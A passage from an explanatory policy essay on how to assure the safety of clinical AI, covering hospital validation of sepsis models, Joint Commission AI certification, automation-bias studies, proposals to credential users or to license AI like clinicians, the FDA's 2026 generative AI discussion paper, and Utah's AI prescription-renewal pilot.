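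Hospitals have also been adopting AI that is harder to test. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, used the 2025 edition of the survey and found generative AI in 77% of hospitals, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common application, used in 73% of hospitals, drafts the clinical note from the audio of a consultation. The paper gives no rates of local testing, so the 2024 figures remain the most recent. Those figures cover predictive models, for which the survey gave sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients whom a model classifies correctly) as examples of accuracy. Those measures don't apply to a drafted note, which someone has to compare with what the doctor and patient said.

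### The Joint Commission's AI certification

If many hospitals can test their models but don't, an accreditor could push them to do it. The Joint Commission took a step in this direction in June 2025, when it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient advocates. The Joint Commission evaluates more than 23,000 healthcare organizations and programs (Joint Commission, 2025), so its standards can spread quickly.

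The partners published nonbinding guidance that September. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, summarizes its seven areas, which run from governance and privacy to staff training. The advice on quality monitoring comes closest to what the system view calls for. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool, what it did about bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. After installation, the hospital should keep testing, putting more effort into tools that closely affect patient care. The guidance also encourages hospitals to report safety events to an independent body, which could help reveal failures too rare for one hospital to notice.

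In June 2026 the Joint Commission turned the guidance into a certification, called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. It covers five areas:

- governance
- data management
- reducing risk and bias
- monitoring, evaluating and validating the safety and effectiveness of AI tools
- transparency, education and training

Hospitals and health systems apply voluntarily and pay a fee based on their type and size. The certification does not validate any AI product. According to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026), reviewers may look for, for example, written policies on permitted and prohibited uses or a plan for finding and reducing bias. For the sepsis alarm, they would ask whether the hospital has a process for monitoring it, which the hospital could have even if the alarm is poor.

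The Joint Commission left the details open on purpose. Ken Grubbs, who runs its accreditation and certification operations, told Healthcare Dive that the standards set out principles and let each organization decide how to apply them. One reason was to avoid overburdening small and rural hospitals. As a result, two certified hospitals may have done very different amounts of testing, and a patient can't tell which one did more.

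Hackensack Meridian Health, the largest health network in New Jersey, became the first to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification in July 2026. According to the network, reviewers examined its AI oversight, privacy safeguards, handling of bias, monitoring, patient education and staff training. The process took three weeks, Healthcare Dive reported, but the network had already been using its own AI governance framework for four years. The network says it traces every AI tool much as surveyors trace a patient's care, according to Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026).

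The certification can't have caused practices that began four years earlier. At best it confirmed them, which is useful to patients and insurers but gives little support to the third claim. Voluntary schemes tend to attract organizations that already meet the standard. The independent hospitals that test least have the weakest reason to apply, since they would have to pay the fee and build the process first, and they can keep their ordinary accreditation and Medicare payments without the certification.

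The Joint Commission could change this by moving the requirements into its ordinary accreditation standards, and Medicare could do so by adding them to its conditions of participation. Whether patients would then be safer depends on how well accreditation works.

### Does accreditation make hospitals safer?

The record of ordinary accreditation is not encouraging. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) compared Medicare patients at 3,337 accredited hospitals with those at 1,063 hospitals that state agencies inspected instead. Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days of admission at the accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that did not meet the study's preset threshold for statistical significance. For six common types of surgery, the death rate was 2.4% in both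 groups. Accredited hospitals had somewhat fewer readmissions for the medical conditions (22.4% against 23.2%), but their patients rated their experience slightly lower.

This was an observational study, so other differences between the hospitals could have hidden a benefit or created the appearance of one. It also compared two kinds of inspection, so it can't show how either group would compare with uninspected hospitals.

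Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) avoided some of these problems by comparing hospitals with themselves. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* covers 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Medicare patients who happened to arrive during a Joint Commission inspection had a 30-day death rate of 7.03%, against 7.21% for those who arrived in the three weeks before or after. Adjusting for differences between the patients narrowed the gap to 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). At major teaching hospitals, the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93% during inspections.

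The effect is small, and its lower limit is close to zero. If it is real, staff take more care while inspectors are in the building and then return to their usual habits. Inspectors may come only once in three years, so a week-long benefit matters little. An alarm that passes inspection could likewise go unwatched until the next one.

Supporters of institutional checks can fairly reply that these studies tested ordinary accreditation, which covers the whole hospital and mostly checks procedures, so any effect on deaths would be diluted and hard to detect. A standard for AI could instead check results, such as the share of sepsis cases that the alarm caught on the hospital's wards last quarter and the share of its alerts that were false. The computer records every score, so the hospital could produce these figures all year, not only when inspectors visit. Laboratory accreditation already relies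 partly on checking results, since laboratories must analyze test samples without knowing the right answers.

That reply is persuasive, but it applies to a standard that nobody has yet adopted for hospital AI. The current certification requires monitoring processes but sets no minimum performance. And a hospital that has the figures still has to act on them. More than 100 healthcare organizations were still using Epic's original sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and nearly three years after the better version came out. Some of them may have had good local results, since even the old model reached an AUROC of 0.84 at one of Wong and colleagues' four sites, but others may never have checked how it performed locally.

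A stricter standard would therefore have to state what a hospital must do when the figures are bad, such as adjust the alert level or switch the alarm off by a certain date. It would also have to provide for hospitals with only a few dozen sepsis cases a year. They could pool their cases with similar hospitals nearby, or a larger hospital system could run the tests for them. Without such help, some would probably give up the alarm to avoid the paperwork, even where it worked.

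## The case for credentialing the individual user

The argument for credentialing users is that the user is the last person who can stop an error before it reaches the patient. Even if a hospital monitors its sepsis alarm all year, a patient can die because a tired doctor believed a wrong score. Users can recognize errors, training makes them better at it, and a credential shows who has the skill. For this to work, users also need time to check the output and the authority to reject it.

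American law is already based partly on this argument, since the exemption for decision-support software depends on clinicians catching its mistakes. If the argument's premises hold, a credential could provide the missing proof that clinicians can do so.

### Errors that nobody sees

The doctor is the last safeguard against a false alarm, because the doctor can examine the patient and decide to wait. But when the software misses a case, the nurse has no alert to question and must notice the illness unprompted, as nurses did before the hospital bought the software.

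People may also look less carefully when an AI tool marks nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 pilot study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. Readers' median sensitivity on those 14 cases was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often and for slightly less time when they used the tool.

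False marks did not have this effect. On the 14 cases where the tool marked something harmless, readers' specificity was higher with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). The study was small, and the researchers included far more AI errors than a clinic would see. Still, readers did badly on the errors they couldn't see, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on the user as the last safeguard.

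Some failures are invisible even to an attentive user. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge a model's accuracy across a population. The poor performance of Epic's first sepsis model went unnoticed in this way.

### Catching wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on visible errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

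| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the danger. Nobody rated the mammograms without seeing the AI's suggestions, so the gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The AI was also fake, and it erred far more often than a product in clinical use would.

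Later experiments, mostly with small groups, have repeated the basic result. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without it.

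In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide among 20 radiology residents. The residents read descriptions of 15 fictional breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and chose what to do next. Those early in their training chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The junior residents often followed the wrong estimates even though they trusted them less than the right ones, with a median confidence of 3 out of 5 compared with 4.

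Medical students are even more vulnerable. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. According to EndoAI (2026), the students had not yet begun their main clinical rotations and answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing examination. Misleading explanations significantly lowered their accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly raise it.

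The pattern suggests that medical knowledge is the main protection. If so, existing training and specialty certification already provide some of that protection. But it is only partial, since even Dratsch's most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, provides some evidence on the other side. It compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot wholesale. But the trial included no deliberate errors, so it can't show whether the doctors would have caught any.

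### What training adds

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* comes closest of any study to testing an AI credential. The randomized trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

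Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. These scores appear to average all six cases, so the gap was probably larger on the three with planted errors. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

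Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. But the trial does show that a certificate for completing this course would not have guaranteed that its holder could catch the errors.

Training may help people get more out of a good model. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another randomized trial from Pakistan, 58 trained physicians completed up to six cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. This trial had no untrained group either, so the gain may have come from the model alone. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored about the same with access to GPT-4 (76%) as without it (74%).

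Courses can also increase doctors' trust in AI. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* (2026) tested general practitioners and internists before and after AI training. Their competence scores improved, and the share who believed that well-used AI was more than 80% accurate in diagnosis and treatment planning nearly tripled. That belief may be correct, but doctors who hold it have less reason to check the AI's answers.

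A better course would have people practise catching errors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, recommends that clinicians assess the patient before they look at the AI's advice, train on simulations that include deliberately wrong recommendations, and pause when the output conflicts with what they see at the bedside. The review also cites a randomized study in which explaining a biased model's output did not fully undo the harm the model caused. A course for the sepsis alarm might show nurses a series of patients with high scores, some of whom are only short of breath from climbing the stairs.

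### What a credential would have to measure

In both language-model trials, the model alone outscored physicians who could consult it, which complicates the case for user checks. The gap was 11.5 percentage points in the Pakistani trial. In the earlier trial, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, far above the physicians. If the model is usually better than its user, a user who disagrees with it more often will remove some errors and add others.

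Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and a user corrects a share c of its errors but wrongly overrules a share f of its correct answers. The net gain in accuracy is 0.10c − 0.90f. A user who corrects half of the errors therefore improves accuracy only if they overrule fewer than about 1 in 18 correct answers. If the model's error rate falls to 2%, the limit is about 1 in 98. This formula counts all mistakes as equally serious, but in sepsis, missing a case is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test. Even so, a credential that rewards users only for doubting the model could easily make patients worse off.

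*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring et al., 2024) found that some radiologists were more accurate with AI and others were less accurate. The study analyzed 140 radiologists who judged chest X-rays with and without AI. For each of 15 findings, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100, and the error was its distance from a reference value. Averaged over all the findings, the effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from an increase in error of about 1.3 points to a decrease of about 1.4.

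Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists gained from AI. When the team combined the three, the radiologists it expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the others by 0.09. Skill without AI did not reliably predict gain either. The link was significant only when the team used the same cases to measure both, and that was a statistical artefact. A radiologist who does badly on a case by bad luck will tend to do better on the second attempt, with or without AI. A before-and-after test for an AI certificate could produce the same artefact.

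These results are compatible with the later findings that senior readers are better at resisting bad advice. Yu and colleagues measured the overall benefit of AI, and an expert who ignores bad advice may ignore good advice too. But the results mean that a credential based on a CV would be a poor guide to who benefits from the tool.

A direct test would be better. It would mix right and wrong AI outputs and score candidates separately on each. The test would have to be long, because if a candidate catches 70% of errors and the test contains only 20, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. A pass would also apply to only one kind of task. A nurse who is good at spotting false sepsis alarms has not shown an ability to judge an AI summary of a patient's history.

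### Skills that may fade

To catch an AI's mistakes, a user needs to be able to do at least some of the work without it, and regular use of AI might erode that ability. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported signs of this among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres, in a study reviewed by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection system with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

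AI may not have caused the fall. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the system arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was steeper in centres with higher starting rates. That pattern could also be the artefact Yu and colleagues warned about, since a centre that starts high partly by luck will tend to drop back.

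A larger study from Norway did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of colonoscopies in the three phases. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after the AI was gone. That final rate was not significantly different from the first once the researchers had adjusted for the patients and other factors.

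The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a modest loss in detection would fit both. The Polish study estimated that the odds of finding a growth were 0.69 times as high after exposure to AI (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For experienced doctors in Norway, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). However, the studies used different AI systems and counted different things, and neither had a control group of doctors who never used AI. In contrast to a loss, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI later performed better.

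The evidence for lasting skill loss from using AI is currently weak. A sensible credential would still expire, and renewal would include some cases done without AI. Doctors usually renew a licence by completing continuing education, which would not reveal a decline in skill.

### Time and authority

The physicians in the Pakistani trials had 75 minutes for at most six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, and no other patients. A ward nurse has much less time and other patients to care for. If Michigan's staff had spent ten minutes checking each patient flagged by Epic's original sepsis model, they would have spent about 80 minutes for each case found. In *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026), Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, says that asking overstretched clinicians to audit every output "is not realistic or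 sustainable long term".

Users also differ in their authority to act on an alert. The doctor can decline to order antibiotics, but the nurse can only decide whether to call the doctor, and neither can change the score that triggers the alert. The hospital controls that score, staffing and what happens to a nurse who ignores an alarm and turns out to be wrong. Credentialing users therefore can't ensure that they use the tool safely unless the hospital manages these things well.

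### Credentials on offer

State medical boards have moved slowly. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) adopted a policy on AI in clinical care in 2024. CLEAR's *FSMB recommendations on use of AI in clinical care* notes that the policy recommends requiring continuing education on AI. The policy also holds doctors responsible for decisions they make with AI, even when an employer supplied the tool, according to Law360. In May 2026 the federation set up a group to draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). None of these steps yet requires doctors to pass a test before using AI.

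The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely, as Pedersen and colleagues mention. The American Board of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine offers a certificate, but despite its name, it is not one of the specialty boards that hospitals and insurers usually look for. Hospitals could also extend privileging to AI tools, as many have with surgical robots, which a surgeon may use only with specific permission. But this would not cover the ward nurses who are the first to read a sepsis alert.

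Some companies already restrict clinical chatbots to people with a licence. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026 (Optometry Times, *New version of ChatGPT launches for clinicians*, 2026). Users need a licence that an outside service can verify and a National Provider Identifier, the number American clinicians use for billing. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* lists physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists as eligible, which excludes most ward nurses. The check is quick and cheap because it relies on the state's earlier decision to license the clinician. But it shows only that the user is a clinician, and the AI-trained physicians whom ChatGPT misled in 2025 were all registered doctors.

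A stricter check would affect many people. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey cited by Optometry Times, 72% of physicians said they used AI in clinical practice, up from 48% a year earlier.

### What happened with clozapine

Medicine has sometimes restricted a product to certified users. Clozapine is an antipsychotic that can help people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed. In a small share of patients, it causes severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. The FDA therefore required the drug's manufacturers to run a safety program. Doctors had to pass a knowledge test and enroll before they could prescribe clozapine, and they had to submit their patients' blood counts. Pharmacies also had to obtain certification.

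The program made the drug harder to get. When it moved to a new computer system in November 2021, so many doctors and pharmacists had trouble enrolling that the FDA temporarily let pharmacies dispense clozapine without the program's authorization. Interruptions are dangerous because patients who suddenly stop taking clozapine can relapse. In November 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the program's requirements were no longer necessary. In February 2025 the agency stopped expecting doctors and pharmacies to take part, and it formally ended the program that June. The FDA kept the warning on the label and still recommends regular blood tests.

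The FDA thus kept the safety check and dropped the paperwork around it. Supporters of AI credentials can fairly answer that psychiatrists had decades to learn clozapine's main danger, whereas users of a new AI product have not. A login system can also check a credential in seconds. But the clozapine program relied on a blood test that clearly shows when a patient is in danger, and nurses have no comparable test for whether a sepsis score is wrong. If only certified staff may act on a sepsis alarm, someone must also decide what happens when none of them is on the ward, such as at night.

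### When the user is a patient

Patients can't be credentialed in any useful sense. A clinic can train someone to use an insulin pump, but it would be absurd to deny people information about their own illness until they pass an exam. Many patients are also frightened, in pain or confused when they need help most.

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA proposed judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The agency said that functions used by patients may be riskier than those used by professionals, because patients may lack the knowledge to recognize an incorrect answer.

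Medicine's usual solution is the prescription, which puts a licensed clinician between the patient and the product. UpDoc, the insulin app, works similarly. This is enough for software that carries out a clinician's plan, but it doesn't help someone at home who asks a chatbot whether chest pain can wait until morning. Restricting clinical chatbots to professionals will not stop that person from using an ordinary one.

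Patients can catch some errors that a doctor would miss. They know what they ate, which pills they took and what their glucose meter showed. If UpDoc repeated a blood sugar reading before calculating the dose, the patient could correct a number it had recorded wrongly. A developer can build in that step, and the FDA can ask for tests with real patients to see whether they notice the mistake. Patients can't be expected to notice that a sensible-sounding dose is wrong for their kidneys, so the developer has to show that the software gets the dose right without their help.

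## Licensing the AI as if it were a clinician

Patients can't hold credentials, and clinicians miss many of an AI's mistakes even after training. Some doctors and lawyers have therefore proposed that the AI itself should qualify for practice, much as a clinician does. Assurance would still target the model or the product built on it, but would use checks that medicine designed for people: an examination, a period of supervised work, a licence limited to certain tasks, and a board that can revoke it.

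The law professor Jane Bambauer made an early case for treating medical AI like a clinician. As The Regulatory Review's *Doctors or Devices?* explains, Bambauer observed that conventional devices take measurements or deliver treatment, while medical AI often combines information and gives advice, as a doctor does. Bambauer considered how software might meet the legal duties that doctors owe. Competence looked easiest, because it depends heavily on memorizing information and applying rules, which Bambauer called "trivially easy" for computers. The harder duties were keeping patients' secrets, warning people whom a patient may endanger, and avoiding conflicts of interest. For instance, a company that sells both medical advice and medical products has a reason to recommend its own products. Bambauer proposed only that regulators change their frame of reference, not that they license medical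 AI.

Later authors have focused on competence, the duty that worried Bambauer least. In November 2025, Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra asked in JAMA Internal Medicine whether it was time to license AI. They argued that device review works best for narrow tools from a single manufacturer, according to a summary by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health policy institute where Bressman is a fellow. With generative AI, one company may build the foundation model, another may adapt it and others may add plug-ins, leaving no one clearly responsible for the whole product.

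Two more proposals followed in 2026. Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal published one in JAMA Health Forum. Patel directs global digital health strategy and regulatory affairs at Google, which builds foundation models and so has a stake in how regulators treat them. In April, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a licence in JAMA for AI systems that plan and carry out clinical tasks without supervision. Bergman told Penn LDI that AI that only helps existing clinicians cannot make up a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians. To fill that gap, AI would have to handle some care with little or no supervision.

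### What a licence would involve

| | Bressman and colleagues | Patel and Blumenthal | Bergman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would license | A new federal digital licensing board, working with the FDA and state medical boards | The FDA or a new public-private national board | A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department |
| Examination | An AI version of the national board exams, covering set competencies | The certification exams that clinicians take | All three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant specialty exams |
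| Supervised practice | A pilot in accredited "implementation centers" | Supervision by expert clinicians, as in a residency | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing the cases |
| Re-testing | Every year, on updated benchmarks | Recertification over time | Licence renewal every one or two years |

Bergman and colleagues would require the AI to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on every step. That is stricter than the rule for people, since about half of candidates score below the median and many of them still become doctors.

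Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. After passing the exams, the AI would see patients there under supervision. If it did well, it would receive a licence for a defined scope of practice in that setting. It might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. It would hand over any case that looked serious. Bressman and colleagues would also have the licence specify how closely a clinician must supervise each task, as agreements for nurse practitioners and physician assistants do.

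Each hospital would then decide what the AI may do there, as it does when it grants a surgeon privileges. Under Bressman and colleagues' plan, the hospital's AI committee could permit fewer tasks than the licence allows, monitor local results, and switch the AI off if it performed below the hospital's thresholds. The hospital would therefore still be responsible for part of the AI's assurance. Bergman considers local validation essential, citing Epic's sepsis model.

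The licensing board would also handle complaints. It could put an AI on probation, order its developer to fix it or add safeguards, or suspend or revoke the licence. A public counterpart to the National Practitioner Data Bank for doctors would list disciplined models and their corrective action plans.

### The FDA's version

The FDA has taken up part of this idea. Its August 2026 discussion paper describes a "competency-based approach" to reviewing generative AI devices and cites both of that year's proposals, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The agency would use methods for testing clinicians in its device reviews, but it is not offering to license AI. It leaves open whether its current legal powers allow it to use these methods.

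How much evidence a developer needs would depend on a grid with two axes, the possible harm from a wrong output and the software's independence. Independence has four levels, and different versions of the sepsis alarm could sit at each of them:

- It displays a risk score (non-directive information).
- It tells the nurse to call a doctor at once (action-directing information).
- It prepares an order for antibiotics that a doctor must approve (action under supervision).
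- It orders the antibiotics itself (fully autonomous action).

The FDA's examples show how the axes combine. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though the software only gives information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A developer can't lower the ranking by adding "talk to your doctor" to what is really an instruction. For chatbots, the FDA would consider how a whole conversation is likely to develop, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions.

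Testing would start with benchmarking, in which the developer runs the product through many test cases without treating any patients. The FDA lists ten areas and would select among them by intended use and risk. Three concern safety: recognizing emergencies, staying within the permitted scope when a user presses the product to exceed it, and admitting uncertainty. Four cover clinical knowledge, gathering information, calculation and communication. Two cover whether answers stay the same when someone rewords or repeats a question, and whether the product works equally well for different groups of patients. The tenth is for agents, which must notice when a tool has failed and get human approval before an irreversible step. A product would also do badly if it were too cautious, for example by sending everyone to the emergency department.

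Benchmarks can't show how a product will work in a real clinic, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. It lists five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

- testing on stored inputs from real patients
- running the product silently alongside normal care, as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis model
- consultations with actors trained to play patients
- having clinicians judge its work on real cases
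- a prospective study, which not every product would need

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is also considering whether independent organizations could run some of the tests and maintain the test data. The grader, even if it is another language model, should be independent of the developers of both the product and the foundation model.

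The FDA would test each finished product and "not the foundation model standing alone", in words that Eglovitch quotes. This differs from licensing an AI like a doctor, who carries one licence from job to job. Suppose two companies build on the same foundation model. One gives it a reliable drug database and a rule for handing over emergencies, and the other gives it neither. A licence for the model would cover both products, though only one might be safe. Bergman made a similar objection to a recent White House order on voluntary review of the most powerful models, saying that it would examine the model, while the clinical risk arises where someone deploys it. Testing every product separately repeats some work, which the FDA hopes to reduce with voluntary files on foundation models.

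The FDA has not decided what standard an AI product must match. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* reports two options: a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or the median clinician in practice. The choice could decide whether a product passes. If the median clinician agrees with the panel on 75 cases out of 100, a product that agrees on 80 outperforms that clinician but still disagrees with the panel on 20.

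### What commenters want changed

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers, foundation model providers and health systems, filed its comments on October 19, the last day of the consultation. It supports the two axes but objects to testing for general "competency", which it thinks would imply that a system has human-like ability. It wants developers to show instead that a product performs specific tasks safely under its intended conditions of use, such as gathering a patient's history or recognizing when to escalate.

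The Chamber's approach is safer where a developer can list the tasks. But the FDA turned to competency because nobody can list everything people will ask an open-ended assistant, so someone must infer from the tested tasks how it will perform on the rest. A medical licence depends on the same kind of inference. If regulators refuse to make that inference for AI, they can authorize narrow products but have no way to vouch for general ones.

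The Chamber also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that two companies don't place similar products at different points on the grid. It worries that a small difference in how a developer describes a product could lead to a much heavier burden. It also opposes presuming that software is riskier because patients use it. It points out that information a patient will discuss at a future appointment is less dangerous than advice to change a dose immediately. That is fair, because a clinician can correct an error in the information before anyone acts on it, but patients who use a product alone at home don't have that protection.

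Other critics think the FDA has left out the most difficult details. Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, the tests that device developers already perform. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) observes that the agency has not said what evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of device. Innolitics, which sells testing and regulatory services to developers, responded more favorably, particularly to the suggestion that stronger monitoring after sale could make up for greater uncertainty beforehand.

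### Exams

A licensing exam covers only a small part of a doctor's work. Boards can accept this because people who have the tested abilities usually have the untested ones too. A candidate who can answer questions about sepsis has spent years around patients, and can almost certainly also copy a number correctly and notice that someone has stopped responding. This inference is less safe for an AI, which may answer every question about sepsis guidelines correctly and still record a blood sugar of 180 as 118, or change its advice when a patient rewords the question.

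Exam scores can also mislead about AI models in ways that matter less for human candidates. The FDA warns that a model's training data may have included public test questions, so the model has effectively seen the answers. Once most models score near the top, a test no longer separates good ones from bad ones. A high score also may not carry over to practice. In the trial that Sánchez reviewed, GPT-4 excelled on its own but barely helped the doctors who could consult it.

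Supporters can reply that none of them would license an AI on exam results alone. The FDA's benchmarks include calculation, rewording and repeated runs, and all three licensing proposals require supervised practice. This answers much of the objection, but it makes the length of the supervised period very important. Suppose an AI seriously harms one patient in 1,000. The chance that none of *n* supervised patients is seriously harmed is 0.999ⁿ, which is 78% for 250 patients and 29% for 1,250. Supervisors would need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of encountering at least one case, which they would still have to recognize.

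### Penalties and copies

The threat of losing a licence deters doctors because their careers depend on having one. Software has no career to lose, so suspending its licence would instead penalise the developer by stopping it from selling the product. Device law already provides this kind of penalty on manufacturers. Developers can also avoid the penalty in a way doctors cannot, by retiring a disciplined model and applying again under another name. To prevent this, a licensing board would have to keep its records by company and track which models were derived from which.

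Boards discipline doctors partly to protect future patients. This is easier with software because a developer can correct every copy of a product at once, whereas retraining a doctor takes time and may fail. One exam also covers all identical copies, so a board could test an AI far more thoroughly than it tests any doctor.

However, every copy of an AI has the same weaknesses. If a doctor misreads a particular rash, the harm is limited to that doctor's patients, and a colleague may notice. An AI that misreads the rash will do so in every clinic that uses it, and asking another copy for a second opinion won't help. The total number of errors may be no higher than among human doctors, but the same kinds of patient will suffer them each time. A board should therefore look for groups of patients on whom the AI does badly, which an average score can hide. Copies may also perform differently from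 one hospital to another because patients, records and staff differ. The licensing proposals address this with local privileges.

Revoking the licence could be difficult too. When a board suspends a doctor, most of the patients can find another. If it suspended an AI, thousands of clinics could lose it on the same day, including rural clinics with no physicians left. The FDA relaxed its rules on clozapine when enrolment problems threatened patients' supply, and an AI licensing board would face similar pressure. The board could reduce the disruption by restricting the AI's tasks one at a time, or by requiring each clinic to have a backup.

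### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone further than these proposals in one respect by letting an AI start work without an exam. On January 6, 2026, the state announced a program in which residents ask a chatbot from Doctronic to renew their prescriptions. The FDA has not authorized the product, and no hospital deploys it. A doctor had to approve every renewal during the first phase, but Doctronic plans to remove the clinician from most individual decisions.

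A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or prescription label. The system then checks a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The original list of renewable drugs had about 190 entries, mostly for chronic conditions.

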